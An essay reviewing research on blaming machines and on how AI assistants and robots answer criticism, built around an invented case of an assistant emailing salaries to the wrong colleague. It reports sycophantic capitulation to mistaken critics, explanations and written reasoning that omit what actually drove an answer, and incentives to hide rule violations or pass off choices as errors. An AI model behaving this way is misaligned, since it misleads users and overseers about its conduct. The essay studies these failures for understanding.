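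The commenter blamed the poster because of what the sister stood to lose. He said the time for such a lesson is when she has to buy a coffee. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also produced verdicts against the poster, but their reason was a lack of empathy with the sister's anxiety, and neither mentioned the risk of pregnancy. If the sister had wanted a coffee, the commenter would presumably have cleared the poster, while the models' reason would still have applied. A score based on verdicts would therefore count both models as correct on this post, even though neither picked up the fact that the human verdict depended on.

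Researchers can test whether a model has learned what blame depends on by changing one fact in a post and leaving the rest alone, as psychologists do with their stories. If it has, its verdict should change when people's verdicts do. Reading the model's explanations is a weaker test, because a model, like a person, can give a reason that didn't produce its verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared explanations on a large scale, using a program that detected six broad themes. The models' explanations appealed to fairness more often than people's did, and to feelings less often. But these themes are too coarse to catch the mistake about the contraceptive, because the comment and the models' explanations were both broadly about harm to the sister.

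### Complaints nobody announces

Forum tests also don't measure whether a program can notice criticism, which it has to do first. The poster has already named the act and asked whether it was wrong, and the researchers tell the model which verdicts it may give. When a chatbot overwrites a user's file, the user may write only "Great, you deleted it again," and the chatbot has to recognise this as criticism.

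Researchers could test whether a chatbot recognises such complaints by looking at what the user says next, a method borrowed from conversation analysis. If the chatbot answers "You're welcome!" and the user writes "I was being sarcastic", the chatbot misread the message. This method would miss misreadings when the user leaves without correcting the chatbot.

The test would also need messages that sound like complaints but aren't. A chatbot that apologised whenever a user seemed upset would catch nearly every real complaint, but it would also apologise when nobody had criticised it, as it would to Ruth for the storm.

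## How a machine should answer criticism

Once a chatbot has recognised that Ruth is complaining about something it did, it can answer as Tom could, by denying the act, justifying it, excusing it or apologising. The right reply depends on what happened, and the wrong one can mislead Ruth about what went wrong.

### Five parts of moral competence

Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, list five things people would expect of a morally competent robot: a system of norms, a vocabulary for talking about them, and the abilities to judge violations, make decisions that respect norms, and discuss violations with others. The list describes what ordinary people expect of one another and isn't meant to define true morality.

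A machine can have some of these abilities without the rest. Small children notice many violations but have trouble following norms themselves. Similarly, a program might spot insurance fraud without being able to decide what to do about it.

A machine has to do more than match an act to a rule. It has to revise its judgment from a few words of explanation, as people do. In one of the paper's examples, Sharon took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people take this to be intentional. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, they have her reason for stealing it, but if they learn that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it stops looking like theft.

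Malle and Scheutz base a robot's communication on the Path Model, so a robot should justify intentional violations and offer excuses for unintentional ones. It also has to know when to withhold criticism, because people will see the robot as low in status.

Large language models have made it easy for a machine to write a fluent excuse or a graceful apology. Choosing between them is still hard, because the choice depends on facts about the machine's own conduct.

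### A file for the wrong Anna

Suppose Ruth uses an office assistant, a program that can read her files and send email for her. Her salary figures were meant for Anna Lind in accounts but have gone to Anna Berg in sales, and Ruth writes to the assistant, "You sent the salaries to the wrong Anna." The table gives a suitable reply for each of four things that might have happened.

| What happened | Kind of reply | What the assistant could write |
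|---|---|---|
| It didn't send the file. | Denial | "I didn't send it. My log shows no email this morning, and the message went out from your phone." |
| Ruth told it to. | Justification | "I sent it to Anna Berg because you asked me to send it to her." |
| It couldn't have known. | Excuse | "I used the address listed for Anna Lind. Someone had entered Anna Berg's address there, and nothing I could see showed that." |
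| It should have checked. | Apology | "You asked me to send it to Anna. I picked one of the two without asking which you meant, and I shouldn't have. I'm sorry." |

In every case the assistant should also offer to ask Anna Berg to delete the file, which is more urgent than deciding whose fault it was.

An apology would be the most agreeable reply in all four cases, but it would do harm in the first. If Ruth didn't send the file from her phone, somebody else may have her phone. If the assistant took the blame, she would be less likely to find that out.

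The justification is weaker if the instruction contained signs of a mistake. If Ruth wrote "Send Anna Berg the salaries, she needs them for the accounts", the assistant had a clue that she had mixed up her colleagues. It would then also owe her an apology, even though it did as she asked. How much it should check also depends on the file. It shouldn't need to ask for confirmation before sending out the lunch menu, for example.

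Malle and Scheutz suggest that a robot could tell its intentional actions from its accidents by checking whether it carried them out as planned. This doesn't work well in the last two cases. The assistant planned to send the file to a particular address and did so. Its mistake was in the plan, like that of Austin's man who aimed at the wrong donkey. To classify its act correctly, the assistant has to compare what it did with both its plan and what Ruth wanted.

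The machine also needs a log of what it did that morning. Without one, it can't honestly give any of the four replies, and it should say that it can't tell whether it sent the file.

### Justifying a choice and explaining an error

Malle and Phillips (2023) studied whether a robot's reasons affect how people judge it when it faces a moral dilemma in which both acting and not acting could break a norm. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots that justified their decisions by a moral principle preserved trust and reduced blame, while robots that gave only a correct causal explanation did not.

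*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* compares explanations with justifications in three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. An explanation gives the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also identifies the norms or values the action upheld. In an invented example, a care robot phones a patient's daughter at night although the patient had asked it not to. The robot could explain the call by saying "Her breathing had slowed", or justify it by adding "and her safety mattered more than her privacy". In the experiments, justifications lowered disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong decision.

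The article concludes that people still blamed the robot for the violation but gave it credit for its ability to make trustworthy decisions in general. This goes beyond the Path Model, in which a good reason only lowers blame. The daughter may think the robot should have respected her mother's wishes, but she now knows what it will prioritize next time.

People seem to find choices harder to forgive than errors. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had participants work with a human or robotic partner and run into a hazard. The partner then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired every aspect of trust the researchers measured, while explaining it as a choice repaired trust in the partner's ability but not in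 its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

The two sets of results are compatible. Most people respect a patient's safety as a reason even if they disagree with the decision, but a teammate who has just walked into danger is unlikely to accept the mission as a justification. A justification probably has to appeal to a value that the listener shares.

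The second result also gives designers a motive to have machines describe choices as errors. Suppose the assistant's developers had set it to ask as few questions as possible because users find them annoying. The assistant could tell Ruth that it had "failed to notice" that there were two Annas. She would probably trust it more than if it had told her about the setting, but she would need to know about the setting to know what to expect tomorrow.

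Hanson and colleagues found a related preference when they studied robots that refuse commands. They varied how wrong a command was and how hard it was for the robot to carry out, from pushing an empty cup onto someone to throwing hot coffee at her. The results suggest that the robot should always mention the norm that the command would violate, even if it also gives other reasons for refusing. In their example, a robot is asked to fetch Bob's backpack so that Alice can guess his laptop password. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would help her.

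### How much robot apologies help

The best recent synthesis of research on robots and trust, a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared attempts to repair trust with making no attempt (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect, though statistically significant, was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

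An apology from a machine may be less convincing because the machine gives up nothing by making it. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) describes an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke participants' trust during a shared task and then tried to repair it. Offering compensation was the most effective strategy, and it also made participants less uncomfortable and more willing to work with the robot again. This fits the finding that people believe apologies more when the person apologizing gives something up. But the robot presumably wasn't giving up anything it wanted, so perhaps people just value the compensation.

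Denial is a poor way for a machine to answer criticism. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest. In an experiment with 82 participants, reported in *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, 2019), people were significantly more likely to retaliate against a robot if its breach of trust looked like a failure of integrity and it then denied the breach.

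The robots in these experiments really had broken trust, so the results don't show what happens when a machine truthfully denies something. The experiments also mostly measure whether people trust the robot afterwards, and more trust isn't always better. Ruth should trust an assistant less if it guesses between two Annas and can't stop doing so. *AI apology* (2025), a review of studies from 2020 to 2023, analyses apologies by their outcome, the interaction, the offence, the recipient and the offender, and recommends that researchers pay more attention to long-term outcomes. That seems right, because a good measure would be whether people's trust matches how the machine later behaves.

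### Giving way to a mistaken critic

Unlike robots that deny everything, language models tend to agree with users, or give in to them, despite evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant would respond to Ruth's complaint by apologising for an email it had never sent.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models change their answers to factual questions when challenged. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then disputed the answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 43.5% of all cases, and a right answer with a wrong one in 14.7%.

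The first kind of change is what anyone would want from a machine that has made a mistake, so it is odd to count it as a fault unless the model would have given way just as easily to a bad objection. The second figure understates the problem. A model can abandon a right answer only if it first gave one, so the figure as a share of right answers must be higher than 14.7%. Newer models have replaced all three, and their rates may be quite different.

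Objections that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer. In an ordinary disagreement, a critic who gives reasons deserves more attention than one who doesn't, and people can check those reasons. A model that changes its answer just because an objection appears to cite a source has learned to give reasons more attention, but not to check them.

Sycophancy also affects how models judge moral disputes. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven models both sides of the same conflict, each told as if the user were that party. In 48% of cases, the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong. Tom and Ruth could each consult the same assistant and come away believing the other owed them an apology.

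Training helps explain this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. People like to hear that they are right, so a model rewarded for their approval will learn to tell them so. A similar gap between what the teachers rewarded and what they wanted led the virtual dogs to pace up and down for treats.

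Making a model stubborn can't be the cure, because some criticism contains new evidence. If Ruth writes "Are you sure?", the assistant has a reason to check its log again, but no reason to expect a different result. If she writes "The email has your signature at the bottom", she has given it a new fact, which it should take seriously even if its log is empty. A good test would therefore include both sound and mistaken criticism and record how often the model concedes to each, so that a model would fail if it always apologised or never did.

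### Accounts that don't match the causes

An assistant that resists mistaken criticism can still give a false account of why it did something. If Ruth asks why it chose Anna Berg, it might reply that Anna Berg came first in the directory. A person might plausibly give this reason, and a model that has learned from human writing could produce it whether or not the directory's order affected the choice.

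*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case, found by tracing the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing had forced its explanation to match its method.

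Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

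People aren't always reliable about their own motives either, but they can usually remember what they did, and listeners know roughly how far to trust them. Listeners have much less experience of how a language model's explanations go wrong.

The assistant should separate what it did from why it did it. It can report its actions from a log, and Ruth can check them. Its account of its reasons is partly guesswork, so it could write, "I sent the file to Anna Berg at 9:14 and didn't ask you which Anna you meant. I may have picked her because you emailed her yesterday, but I can't be certain." This is less satisfying than a confident reason, but it gives Ruth the fact that matters most for blame, which is that the assistant could have asked.

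### Rewarding a model for owning up

If a model loses reward whenever it is caught breaking a rule, training gives it an incentive to hide violations. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to remove this incentive in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and says whether it followed them. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits there affects the reward for its original answer.

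They trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks designed to make it misbehave. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. It sometimes confessed to something its answer had concealed.

A model's confession is informative for almost the opposite reason to a costly apology. The model loses nothing by confessing, so it has no reason to lie. This works only as long as the model loses nothing. If a company used confessions to decide which answers to penalise, it would give the model a reason to hide things again.

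Confessing also doesn't prevent the violation, and a model can't confess to what it hasn't noticed. An assistant that didn't notice there were two Annas would honestly report that it had followed its instructions. The method is better suited to dishonesty than to the carelessness Ruth is complaining about.

Developers have also published guidance on how their models should behave in such cases. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to take ownership of their mistakes and try to learn from them, as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's phrasing change the factual content of an answer. Both pieces of advice make sense in Ruth's case. If the assistant grovelled, she might feel obliged to reassure it. Only tests can show how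 closely a model follows such guidance, however.

### When the machine is the critic

Machines may also have to criticise people, and a robot's failure to object can affect what people think is permissible. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, describe earlier experiments in which someone told a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that contained two. After the robot asked which one, participants were more inclined to think that destroying a computer there would be permissible. Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot should sometimes rebuke people even when doing so is impolite. They draw on the Confucian idea that a good friend objects when you go wrong.

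Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, offer a deliberately simple model of how harsh the robot should be. Let *s* be how severe the violation really is, *b*ᵢ how severe observer *i* thinks it is, and *r* how severe the robot's rebuke makes it sound. Let *F* be how much the rebuke threatens the offender's public image, and *m*ᵢ how much that image matters to him in front of observer *i*. The value of the rebuke is then

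*U* = Σᵢ (|*s* − *b*ᵢ| − |*s* − *r*|) − Σᵢ *m*ᵢ × *F*.

The first sum is the moral benefit of correcting what each observer believes, and the second is the social cost. The offender counts as one of the observers. The full version adds a penalty for misrepresenting the severity.

As an invented example, suppose that someone insults a teammate in front of two others. The insult has a severity of 6, but all three think it is a 2. A rebuke that conveys 6 has a moral benefit of 3 × 4 = 12. If *F* is also 6 and each *m*ᵢ is 0.5, the cost is 9 and the total is 3. A softer rebuke that conveys 4, with an *F* of 4, has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 6, so the total is 0. If the offender cares three times as much about his image, both rebukes score below zero and the robot should keep quiet. As long as *F* rises in step with *r*, a softened rebuke is never the best choice. People often soften their criticism,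 so either *F* rises faster than *r* or the model leaves something out.

Wen and Williams acknowledge several omissions. Losing face before 112 people is hardly worse than losing it before 102, so the harm shouldn't grow in proportion to the audience. The victim may not want a robot to speak for her. Some embarrassment may do the offender good, but a robot that gave this too much weight might look for chances to shame people in public. The example also treats silence as neutral, though the experiments with the two computers give reason to doubt that it is.

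Wording matters as well as severity. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) showed 200 online participants short videos in which a man called Riley makes an improper request of a robot while his teammate Sam is out of the room. The requests ranged from playing a prank on Sam to tampering with his pay. The robot refused in one of four styles, and participants rated each refusal from 1 to 7.

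| Style of refusal | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt and direct | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct but formal, with apologies or deference to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar and indirect, as between friends | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People preferred the direct styles. One participant complained that the robot had answered some requests without a clear yes or no. Mott and colleagues conclude that a robot should match its harshness to the offence but use only direct language.

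Their results support the second half of this advice better than the first. They predicted that a refusal would seem more proportionate when its style matched the severity of the request, but found evidence against this. They suggest that the offences may have covered too narrow a range. The replies also covered too narrow a range, since even the blunt style scored only 3.83 on a scale from extremely polite (1) to extremely harsh (7). The study therefore offers little evidence of how people would react to a robot that overblamed.

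Many participants worried more about problems that the robot couldn't fix by changing its wording. About 20 mentioned the data it collected or where that data might go, and some asked whether it would report Riley to a supervisor. Others asked what authority it had over the team. A mild remark from a machine that keeps records and reports to a supervisor can be more threatening than a harsh one from a colleague.

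### Whether it makes sense to blame a machine

People already blame machines. Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026), in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, reviewed 36 studies and found that people credit machines with a "partial" form of moral agency. In some dilemmas people blame a robot more than a human, for example when it declines to sacrifice one person to save several. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar patterns of judgement in the United States and Japan.

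Malle and Scheutz think that blaming a robot can make sense as a way of teaching it, because blame gives an offender reasons not to repeat the violation. Blame can therefore regulate a robot that is able to learn and to take the blame into account next time. In their view, the robot doesn't need free will in any deep sense, only the ability to choose actions based on its goals and knowledge.

Many assistants don't meet even this condition. If Ruth's assistant forgets each conversation when it ends, her complaint can improve its behaviour only for the rest of that conversation. Strawson's account raises a further doubt. If resentment responds to a lack of goodwill or regard, it is misplaced towards a program that has no attitude to Ruth.

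Blaming the machine may also let people off too lightly, as blaming a dog for a bite lets off its owner. If the company set up the assistant to email salaries without asking questions, Ruth's complaint should reach whoever chose that setting.

This last objection is a reason to blame the company, but it doesn't rule out blaming the assistant too. Blaming the assistant can mean judging that it was at fault or telling it so. The judgment can be useful whatever one thinks of the assistant's inner life, because the Path Model's questions locate the failure, and a failure to ask needs a different fix from an error in the directory. Telling the assistant it was at fault is useful only if the assistant, or someone who can change it, will act on what Ruth says.

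### Apologising without remorse

Critics of machine apologies argue that "I'm sorry" is misleading when nobody feels sorry. Someone who reads "I feel terrible about this" from an assistant may believe it has a conscience and so rely on it when no one is checking. Experiments showing that people respond well to such language don't answer the objection. In PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, the researcher Zhang cautions that a study of how users perceive a chatbot doesn't show that it has moral emotions.

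The case in favour rests on people already accepting apologies without remorse from other sources. When a railway company apologises for a late train, few passengers think the company feels remorse. They take the apology as an admission of responsibility and perhaps a promise. An assistant can do the same without claiming to have feelings, for example by saying "I should have asked which Anna you meant." Malle and Scheutz similarly suggest that people would judge whether a robot cares by its actions, such as paying attention and helping, more than by its internal structure.

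On this view, the promise matters more than the feeling, and it is also what a machine is most likely to get wrong. "It won't happen again" is false if the assistant will have forgotten the conversation by tomorrow. If it can save an instruction, it could write, "I've added a rule to ask you whenever two people share a first name." Ruth can then check the settings for the rule.
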